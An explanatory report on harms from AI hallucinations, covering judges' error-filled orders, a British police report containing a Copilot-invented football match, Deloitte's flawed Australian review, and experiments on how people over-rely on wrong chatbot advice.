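In 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that contained similar errors. Henry Wingate's July order in Mississippi paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Julien Neals's order in New Jersey contained made-up quotations. He explained that an intern had used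 ChatGPT for legal research, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) reports.

Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that both judges said the orders had skipped their offices' usual review. These offices normally catch lawyers' mistakes, but this time they issued orders with errors of their own. Lawyers for the state of Mississippi raised the errors in Wingate's order. A person without a lawyer might not have noticed them or dared to challenge a judge.

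An error by a judge can also do more damage than one by a lawyer, because a judge's order can take effect at once, while a lawyer's invented case has no legal force unless a court accepts it. Other lawyers may then cite the order, which would give its errors the kind of false authority that bixonimania gained from a medical journal. The problem extends beyond the United States, since Charlotin's database also attributes four invented cases to a judge in India.

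Wingate removed his order from the public record because he thought a flawed opinion would confuse people. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had written to both judges about the errors, wanted them to restore the originals so the public could see what had happened. A court could meet both concerns by keeping the original and clearly marking it as withdrawn.

Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* describes the safeguards that Judges Neals and Wingate adopted after the faulty orders. Neals banned clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI and introduced several levels of review. Wingate now requires an independent review of every draft and a printout to verify each cited case. The printouts are the more practical safeguard because they can expose a false citation even if nobody admits to using AI.

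### Whether sanctions and new rules help

Most US lawyers in the database received no fine. By Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 entries include a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of just over $110,000. Vaquill also counted 116 entries with a professional sanction. The sums include orders to pay the other side's legal fees, which compensate people for time spent searching for cases that don't exist.

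The fines have not stopped the problem. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. There might have been more without the fines, because AI use was also growing. But a fine can deter only people who know they are taking a risk and expect to get caught.

Sanctions may do more to make people correct a mistake promptly. In February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Heavier penalties could instead give people more reason to hide what happened. *California Courts Send Clear Message* (Toral, Bac and Soholt, 2026) reports that a California prosecutor who cited three invented cases blamed "scrivener's errors". A Justice Department lawyer told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, but didn't say that the errors came from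 AI.

The heaviest sanctions can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who punished a lawyer's false citations by ending the case. A client can lose a valid claim this way. Liu and colleagues fear that large fines will drive people who represent themselves to stop using AI altogether, while those who can pay for lawyers and databases keep its benefits.

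Florida has changed its court rules to require lawyers to confirm explicitly that they have checked their citations, and Texas and California have proposed similar rules. Lawyers in federal court already certify, by signing a filing, that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The extra confirmation may remind a busy lawyer to check, but LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases.

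Requiring evidence of the check would be more effective. In January 2026, a federal court in Montana ordered one man to file a paper copy of every authority he cited. Schwartz submitted fake copies, but Castel could read them, and the nonsense in them helped to expose the fraud. A link to an official or independent database would be harder to fake, and court staff could use it to confirm in seconds that a case exists, which would leave them more time for the slower job of checking whether it supports the argument.

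Such a rule would be fair only if everyone could get the decisions for free. Canada comes close, because the non-profit CanLII publishes judgments from all Canadian courts, with nearly complete coverage since 2001. One Canadian tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". In the United States, many people without a lawyer would first have to pay for access.

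## An invented football match in a British police report

A police report to a local council may have no reader with a reason to doubt it, unlike a court filing, which opposing lawyers check for mistakes. In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's council a report that mentioned a match that never took place, between the London club West Ham United and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Microsoft's Copilot had made up the match, and the police were using the report to justify keeping Maccabi supporters out of an upcoming match in the city.

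Maccabi were due to play at Aston Villa on 6 November. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, in which police, council officials and others advise on safety at sports grounds, decided that no away fans should attend. Such bans are very rare, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer publicly called this one wrong. The Home Secretary then asked Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, to investigate. Cooke's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) is based on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the group's meetings. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee questioned the police twice in its own inquiry and published its findings in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

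### The ban came before the report

The police at first expected Maccabi fans to attend. On 1 October, an officer held a video call with Dutch police about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The force changed its mind after that call and after reading official Dutch reports. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so Cooke couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

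The police briefed the safety group in person on 7 October. Two days later, its chair told them their preference for no away fans had met "challenge" and asked for a clearer rationale. The operation's senior commander replied on 10 October with a letter about Amsterdam that contained several inaccurate claims. The Home Affairs Committee later learned that some of the letter's information came from an AI search. The group decided to ban away fans on 16 October, after another spoken briefing.

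The invented match appeared in a longer report that the police wrote for a further meeting on 24 October. The government wanted the group to look at other options, and the chair said the group would use the report to consider the matter afresh. The police wrote that Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham in the Europa Conference League. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that night, in a different competition.

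Many accounts get this order wrong. *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has the mistake in its title. Even the IOPC, the police misconduct watchdog, has said the 24 October report underpinned the ban. The police may have run the Copilot search earlier, and Cooke thought the commanders would already have had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. But he gave no date for the search, and he found that the spoken briefing on 16 October didn't include the report's false claims.

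### The checks that nobody made

Finding the error would have taken minutes. Karen Bradley, who chairs the committee, asked in Parliament why nobody had phoned the Metropolitan Police, London's force, to ask how the West Ham match had gone (Hansard, *Thursday 26th February 2026*, 2026).

The staff member who ran the search could have looked up West Ham's results. The force has a dedicated structure for validating intelligence, but Cooke found that some of the material in the report never went through it. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. The commander who wrote it missed the error, as did the senior leaders who apparently approved it.

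The safety group could have questioned the report too, but it relied heavily on the police for advice about public order. The Home Affairs Committee understood why members hesitated to second-guess specialists, but criticised them for not challenging claims about events in Amsterdam that were a matter of public record. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told MPs he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, although in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted that intelligence.

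By then, nobody reading the report could tell that a chatbot had supplied part of it. Copilot shows its answers in its own window, usually with links and a reminder that AI can make mistakes. None of that carries over when somebody copies a sentence into another document. The sentence then appears beside real police intelligence, under the force's name, and a senior officer presents it. Readers of a scientific paper can at least look up the title of an invented reference, but here the only visible source was the police, whose name gave the claim false authority.

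The report's errors also spread further. An officer told Cooke that the force had based its main messages to the media on the report.

### From social media to Google to Copilot

In November, The Sunday Times reported that Dutch police disputed the force's account of Amsterdam. The policing minister, Sarah Jones (2025), then asked Chief Constable Craig Guildford where the intelligence had come from and how confident he was in it. Guildford assured her that the force relied on "robust and credible" intelligence (West Midlands Police, *CC Letter to Sarah Jones MP*, 2025). He had spoken at length to the officer who called the Dutch police, and he believed the officer's account. But that call was only one of the report's sources, and Guildford wrote little about the rest. He also enclosed an independent review of the force's work, dated 20 October, three days before the date on the report.

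Guildford gave three explanations of the West Ham match in six weeks. On 1 December he told MPs that it came from "social media scraping" (the automated collection of posts) and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said "We do not use AI". According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, he said an officer had found nothing in football intelligence systems and had "basically Googled" previous matches. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) quotes him as blaming "one individual doing one Google search". On 12 January he wrote to the committee that the match had come from Copilot, and apologised.

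Someone else in the force had told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford hadn't known this on 6 January and hadn't meant to mislead it. But others in the force had disclosed the use of AI by then, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

Guildford could easily have tested his second explanation before he gave evidence. If an ordinary Google search had found the match, a web page should have mentioned it, and he could have asked to see that page.

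### Confirmation bias

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced both the police's recommendation and how strongly they argued for it. The inspectorate defines this bias as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). Unlike automation bias, it doesn't depend on a machine, since someone with confirmation bias would accept the same claim from a newspaper or a colleague if it fitted their beliefs.

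The report's other errors are the best evidence for this finding:

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, and recalled mentioning 5,000 for a match in Paris |
| Over 200 Maccabi fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
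| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans seriously assaulted taxi drivers | Official reports mention one assault on one driver |
| They threw innocent people into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

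Every error about Amsterdam in the table made the disorder, or the fans' part in it, look worse. The claim about the river even described a victim as an attacker. If the police had only been careless, some of their mistakes should have made the fans look less dangerous.

The police also missed or left out evidence on the other side. They had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were talking about arming themselves against the visitors but, according to Bradley, didn't pass it on to the safety group. They consulted only the Dutch police, though Maccabi had played in other countries more recently. They didn't speak to representatives of the local Jewish community until after recommending the ban. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or malign intent had influenced any officer.

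Chatbots can make confirmation bias worse because they quickly produce support for whatever the user has in mind. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, asked ChatGPT for cases that helped his side and got them. The Birmingham police were also looking for support, because the chair had asked them to justify a view they already held. We can't tell whether they asked Copilot a leading question, because the committee saw the evidence about the search in confidence. They might have just asked for Maccabi's previous matches in Britain and been less inclined to check an answer that suited them.

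### How far AI was to blame

The ban would probably have gone ahead without Copilot. By 9 October, the day before it sent the first document that the Home Affairs Committee links to an AI search, the force already preferred to exclude away fans. It had real grounds for concern, including likely protests and its experience of serious disorder by fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw in 2023. The committee couldn't rule out that local political pressure had played a part. Cooke found the spoken briefings that preceded the decision largely accurate.

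Some of the false claims have not been shown to involve AI. Guildford eventually told MPs that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". People made that mistake and the West Ham one in much the same way, by writing down something plausible without confirming it.

Even so, the Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, like the invented match. The force's assessment of Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for the ban. AI-derived claims in the 10 October letter were more likely to have influenced the decision than the match, which the safety group learned of eight days after the decision. The committee hasn't published enough to show which claims came from Copilot, so nobody outside can tell how much they mattered.

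The report's practical effect is also uncertain. The group could have lifted the ban after its new meeting, but Maccabi didn't take up their tickets, so the away fans might have stayed at home anyway. The damage to trust in the police is clearer, particularly among Jewish people in Birmingham, although the ban itself and the late consultation also contributed.

### Consequences for the police

On 14 January 2026, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she no longer had confidence in Guildford. He retired that month. The Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* reported that he received £57,800 when he left. Jacques reported that Guildford himself had used AI to compile the false intelligence, but Cooke made no such finding.

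In August 2026, the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It saw signs that Guildford, the staff member and one of the officers may have committed gross misconduct. They allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog had not yet decided whether anyone should face a hearing.

The inspectorate published its final report the following month. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate recommended that chief constables put strong quality checks on intelligence that staff produce with AI. It also recommended that members of safety groups declare when they have used AI and have a person verify the output.

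West Midlands Police has also barred AI from similar intelligence work. A ban might not have prevented the error, because the Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was already unauthorised. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, found that on 17 September 2025 an ethics panel had asked the force about Copilot training. An assistant chief constable replied that the force had a written policy on permitted uses and was still working out what training staff needed.

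A rule that every factual claim must come with a source the reader can open would be harder to evade than a ban on AI or a requirement to declare its use, because it would work even if the writer hid the use of AI. It would also have exposed the figure of 5,000 officers.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A few months earlier, the consulting firm Deloitte had made a similar mistake in Australia. The government's employment department had hired the firm for about A$440,000 to review an automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the review in mid-2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book, supposedly by a law professor at his university. The review also cited made-up academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

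In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed. But the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which Rudge took as a sign that the original claims had never rested on any particular evidence. In Birmingham, too, the police produced much of their written evidence after reaching their conclusion.

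The Australian error was easier to find because the review was public and had a reference list, so an outsider with the right knowledge could spot a book that didn't exist. The Birmingham report was confidential until somebody leaked it. The Australian refund returned some public money but left open whether the review's advice about jobseekers was sound.

### What an official inquiry can establish

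An inquiry can obtain internal documents, question the people involved and compare their accounts. This is how Cooke got a member of the force to identify Copilot while its chief constable was still denying that the force used AI. Someone counting AI incidents from news reports in December 2025 would have had little reason to include the case. A count today would include it, but a single entry can't show that the ban came before the report or that most of the known errors have no proven link to AI.

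Inquiries also have limits. Cooke couldn't recover the discarded notes of the Dutch call, and he called his views preliminary. The Home Affairs Committee relied partly on evidence it couldn't publish, so readers have to trust its judgement about what came from Copilot.

One inquiry also can't show how often this happens. Judge Henry Wingate issued a faulty court order in Mississippi three months before the ban, although the MP David Reed told the House of Commons that, to his knowledge, no public body had previously based a decision on an AI hallucination. Investigators collected 200 documents on the Birmingham case because the ban had become a national controversy, and the policing of a routine league match doesn't get that scrutiny. To estimate how often police reports contain invented material, researchers would need to trace each factual claim in a random sample of reports to its source.

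## Experiments in which the assistant gave wrong answers

In an experiment, researchers can give a chatbot to some people and not to others, and decide in advance when it will be wrong. They can then compare the two groups, whereas nobody can rerun the Birmingham decision to see what the police would have written without Copilot. In two such studies that drew wide attention in 2026, people who got bad advice did worse than people who got none, and access to the chatbot made people more confident in their answers.

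### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles in three experiments. Each puzzle had a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. Gizmodo gives a well-known example of this type: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is 5 minutes because each machine makes one widget in that time.

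In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each puzzle, made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles where it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 percent of those where it was set to give the wrong one.

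People never asked the chatbot about nearly half the puzzles, and these averages include those puzzles. When they did ask, they followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time.

Across all three experiments and a small online sample, participants followed wrong advice 73.2 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent in the first experiment alone. The combined figure includes a group that Shaw and Nave paid for right answers and told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. That group followed wrong advice 57.9 percent of the time.

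Neither rate measures how many errors the chatbot caused. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person who accepts an AI answer might have given that answer anyway. This matters here because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, usually by giving the same tempting answer.

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles compared with working alone, and people asked for advice on 52.8 percent of the puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't ask it, wrong advice caused roughly 27 extra errors for every 100 times someone received it. People accepted the advice about 80 times in 100, so most of those who accepted it would probably have made a mistake without it.

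*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, also had a comparison group without AI. People who saw wrong AI suggestions made more wrong decisions than that group did. When the AI gave a wrong label without reasons, participants recruited online were wrong 75.5 percent of the time and experienced tutors 66.0 percent.

Shaw and Nave also asked people how confident they were. Those with the chatbot averaged 77.0 out of 100, and those without it averaged 65.3. The chatbot group was slightly more accurate overall, so some of the extra confidence was justified. But people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot weren't significantly less confident than those who got fewer. In a later experiment that asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

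### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In their other two experiments, Shaw and Nave tested whether the circumstances changed the result. In one, they limited half of the participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. In the other, they gave half of the participants immediate feedback, and 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer.

| Condition | Without AI | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
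| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the top two rows, the scores with advice cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice, so they can't be compared directly with those in the bottom two. Everyone in these experiments did only one puzzle without AI, so the scores without AI are less precise.

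The time limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. It didn't clearly change how often people followed wrong advice, but those who rejected wrong advice were less likely to find the right answer when time was limited. Correct advice was especially helpful then, because people did so badly on their own.

Payment and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. People also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

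Even so, wrong advice lowered the paid group's accuracy by 18.7 points compared with working alone, and the unpaid group's by only 11.7 points. Paid people put more effort into the puzzles and did much better without AI, so their accuracy had further to fall.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The feedback also showed people that this chatbot made mistakes, and users seldom find that out so quickly. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, didn't find out for two weeks that the chatbot he used had made mistakes.

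### Questions about details in films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro studied whether people with a chatbot still admit that they don't know something. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details seldom appear in online text, so a language model is likely to make them up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

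The headline results come from different parts of the study:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "I don't know" | 44% | 3% | One experiment with 310 people |
| Answered correctly | 27.5% | 9.2% | Unpaid groups from several experiments |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 | Unpaid groups in the one experiment that measured it |

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents these figures together, as if they described the same people. In the experiment that measured confidence, "I don't know" answers fell from 17 to 1 percent. The researchers suspect that asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess. The effect went in the same direction in every experiment, but the drop from 44 to 3 percent was the largest.

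People in the first two experiments had little reason to decline to answer, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer. The researchers then offered some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Under that rule, anyone less than 50% sure of an answer does better on average by saying "I don't know".

When the researchers repeated the rule before every question, people with AI said "I don't know" 8 percent of the time, up from 2 percent without payment. They also asked the chatbot less often, and their accuracy rose from 11 to 16 percent. But 76 percent of their answers were still wrong, which works out to a loss of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost only about half a cent per question, largely because they said "I don't know" 41 percent of the time.

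In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, much as AI summaries appear above search results. Among unpaid participants, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35 to 1 percent, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

### Is it surrender?

Shaw and Nave observed what they call "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task, such as a sum, but keep reasoning about the whole. They counted following wrong advice as surrender, and rejecting it and finding the right answer as offloading.

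This classification uses the final answer to measure scrutiny. Someone who works through the widget puzzle but makes the tempting mistake will agree with a wrong chatbot and be counted as having surrendered. The count also leaves out people who copy a right answer without reading it. In the first experiment, people accepted right advice more often than wrong advice, so at least some of them were checking.

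Whether it was reasonable to follow the chatbot depends on what participants knew about it. Shaw and Nave told them that they had access to ChatGPT but not that some of its answers were rigged, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). Many participants had probably used ChatGPT before and found it good at short puzzles. If someone expects it to be right 95 percent of the time and expects to solve about half of the puzzles alone, copying its answers will seem both faster and more accurate.

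The researchers accept this point. Nave told The Capitol Forum that surrendering to AI makes sense when the AI is right. Shaw told Dolan (2026) something similar in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, adding that the important thing is knowing when AI is helping you think and when it is thinking for you.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests that it is more useful to distinguish appropriate delegation from deference that goes beyond what a system has shown it can do. The closest test of this is the group with feedback, who could see the chatbot fail and still followed more than half of its wrong advice. This is the study's best evidence that they trusted it too much, but with only seven puzzles, they had few chances to learn how unreliable it was.

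The puzzles were also easy to check. A person who doubts the answer of 100 minutes only has to work out what one machine does. But most participants earned nothing extra for being right, so even ten seconds of checking may not have seemed worth the trouble.

The film questions were much harder to check, because people had only their memory of the film to check the answers against. The researchers didn't record whether anyone checked another source. They argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, since the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, or which model they were using. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading chatbots, the chatbots were often right on every question except the hardest, so someone used to them had some reason to trust an answer about a film.

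The fall in accuracy is better evidence of over-reliance than the fall in "I don't know" answers. Someone who doesn't know the answer loses little by repeating a chatbot's guess when wrong answers aren't penalized. But people with AI also gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some of them must have abandoned an answer they knew or could have worked out. The researchers point out that people normally give too little weight to advice from other people, which makes this result more surprising.

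*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies the term outside the laboratory, to students who used AI for mathematics practice. It infers surrender from patterns that varied with the students' age and supervision. Such records can show that students learned less, but it is harder to tell from them how carefully a student read an answer.

### What the rigged error rates do

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the one in the film study was wrong almost every time. High error rates make it easier to study how people respond to errors, since a chatbot that failed on one puzzle in a hundred would require a huge experiment to produce enough of them. But they also make the harm look more common than it would be in ordinary use. If people accept 80 percent of wrong answers, they will accept 40 errors per 100 answers from a chatbot that is wrong half the time and 4 from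 one that is wrong 5 percent of the time, assuming they check both equally carefully.

Even with half of its answers wrong, Shaw and Nave's chatbot slightly improved people's overall accuracy. If *r* is the share of puzzles on which it is right, the results of the first experiment give:

average accuracy = *r* × 71.0% + (1 − *r*) × 31.5%

When the chatbot is right half the time (*r* = 50 percent), people average about 51 percent, compared with 45.8 percent alone. They break even when it is right about 36 percent of the time. With payment and feedback, the break-even point rises to about 53 percent, because people then do better alone. These figures assume that people would treat the chatbot the same way however reliable it was, which is doubtful. The low break-even points also depend on the puzzles, since wrong advice does little harm to people who would have been wrong anyway.

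People may behave quite differently when the advice is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI advice was right 75 percent of the time, and participants rejected it in 30.5 percent of trials. Most of those rejections were mistakes:

| Advice | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right (75% of trials) | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| Wrong (25% of trials) | 15.3% | 9.7% |

Someone who followed every piece of advice would have been right 75 percent of the time. The participants were right at most 63.9 percent of the time, assuming that everyone who rejected wrong advice then found the right answer. They made more mistakes by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, although they accepted 61 percent of the wrong advice.

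*The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have studied under-reliance much less than over-reliance. It gives the example of people who hesitated to accept a model's predictions even when the model was far more accurate than humans. An experiment that uses only wrong advice can't detect under-reliance, because rejecting the advice is always correct.

Low stakes are another limitation. A puzzle worth 20 cents gives people little reason to check, so these experiments may overstate how readily people accept errors at work. But high stakes don't guarantee checking, since lawyers have put their careers at risk by citing cases they hadn't looked up.

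Wrong AI answers can also mislead doctors, at least when they diagnose fictitious patients. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six such patients and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, ChatGPT's suggestions contained serious planted errors. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted it, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free suggestions. The trial shows that this training wasn't enough to cancel out the effect of bad advice. It doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, because both groups had it.

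### Warning labels

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two main kinds. Some encourage people to consider the evidence themselves, and others help them understand how reliable the system is. A warning label is the simplest remedy of the second kind and the cheapest for a company to add.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a prominent version of ChatGPT's own warning on 186 medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw an argument for the other diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT, and could change their minds. Students switched 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

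The title claims more than this result can support. Few students switched without the warning, so the warning had little room to reduce switching. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a switch or more than doubling them. And the researchers had given the cases signs of both diagnoses, so switching wasn't clearly a mistake. A fairer test would use wrong advice that many people accept, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

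Other studies also give little reason to rely on general warnings. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the experiments and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They describe a trial by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people got AI advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. Showing a permanent disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and giving advice that only implied its answer each reduced over-reliance in some conditions. But they generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

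Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that a warning might change: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Most experiments measure only whether people act on the answer. If a warning has no effect on their decisions, it may have failed to make them doubt the answer, which a better warning would fix. Or they may have had doubts but no practical way to check, and a better warning would not fix that.

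More specific information seems to work better. In one study in the review, describing where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A reader warned that a model often invents page numbers knows to look them up, whereas a general warning that it can make mistakes applies equally to every sentence. Links to sources may also help by making an answer easier to check. The evidence for specific warnings is still limited, and someone has to find out where each system fails and update the warnings when the model changes.

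### Answering before seeing the advice

Dolan reports that Shaw advises users to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge or refine it. This should help because someone who already has an answer will notice when the chatbot disagrees. In the film study, for instance, someone who had written down "red and white" would have had to cross it out to accept a wrong colour. But neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues tested this remedy.

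Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they can take the system's advice. Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found in 2021 that cognitive forcing could reduce over-reliance in decisions about nutrition. According to Communications of the ACM, people already inclined to reason things through benefited most. Shaw and Nave found that such people were already less vulnerable to wrong advice, so cognitive forcing may be least useful to the people most likely to accept it.

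Answering first can also make people too attached to their own answers. All the medical students in the warning trial answered before they saw any advice, and they moved only 15 percent of the way towards it on average, compared with 30 percent in earlier research on advice. We can't tell how much of this reluctance came from answering first, because every student did so, and they may have distrusted ChatGPT's diagnoses. If the advice had been reliably better than their own judgement, they would have missed right answers by ignoring it so often.

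Communications of the ACM reports that people also tend to abandon systems that demand more effort. A hospital can require its doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but someone planning dinner can switch to a chatbot that answers right away. Requiring users to answer first therefore seems most practical where mistakes are serious and an employer controls the software.

### Signs of over-reliance while people work

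A remedy for over-reliance on AI would be less of a nuisance if it appeared only when people were relying on AI too much. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of over-reliance in how people use a mouse and keyboard. They recruited 77 people at two universities to complete a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan with a GPT-4 chatbot, and planted plausible errors in its answers. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, copying and pauses, and the researchers measured how far the errors had carried over into each person's finished work.

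People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit what they pasted. Those who let more errors through often skipped that reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answers. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the statement anyway. Such a question can look like scrutiny in a log, as Schwartz's question to ChatGPT about *Varghese* would have.

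These patterns are correlations, and the set-up may have encouraged some of them. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made its help necessary, so people had less opportunity to check its answers than they might have at home. Copying a whole paragraph is also sensible when the paragraph is right. If the chatbot were usually reliable, a system that interrupted everyone who copied a paragraph would raise many false alarms, and people might learn to dismiss them unread. The researchers suggest using the signs to trigger help at the right moment. Testing this would require an experiment that measures both the errors people catch and the good advice they reject.

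## Dermatologists and the sources an AI cites

Shaw and Nave couldn't tell which participants would have made the same mistakes without the chatbot's help, because nobody recorded an answer before opening the chatbot. Researchers at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg had dermatologists answer before and after seeing an AI system's advice. They also asked the dermatologists whether the sources the AI cited supported its advice.

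In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant called CORA. For each question, a language model searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then checks whether the passages it found are enough to answer it. If they aren't, it searches again, for up to three searches in total. Another model then receives the ten most relevant passages, picks an answer and lists the passages it used.

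Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. All but three had finished their specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after it. For each question, the doctor first chose an answer alone. The doctor then saw CORA's choice with the passages it cited, and marked each passage as supporting that choice or not. Finally, the doctor kept or changed the original answer.

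CORA gave no written argument for its choice, so the doctors saw only the passages as support for it. Its mistakes were genuine, unlike those that Shaw and Nave planted, and nobody told the doctors that some of its answers were wrong.

### What the average hides

The doctors answered 70.8 percent of the questions correctly on their own and 82.6 percent after seeing CORA's advice. Thirty-seven of them improved, eight scored the same and one got worse. The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without help or with an ordinary textbook, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

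The published counts can be broken down by who was right to begin with:

| Doctor alone | CORA | Decisions | Doctor right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All decisions | | 736 | 608 |

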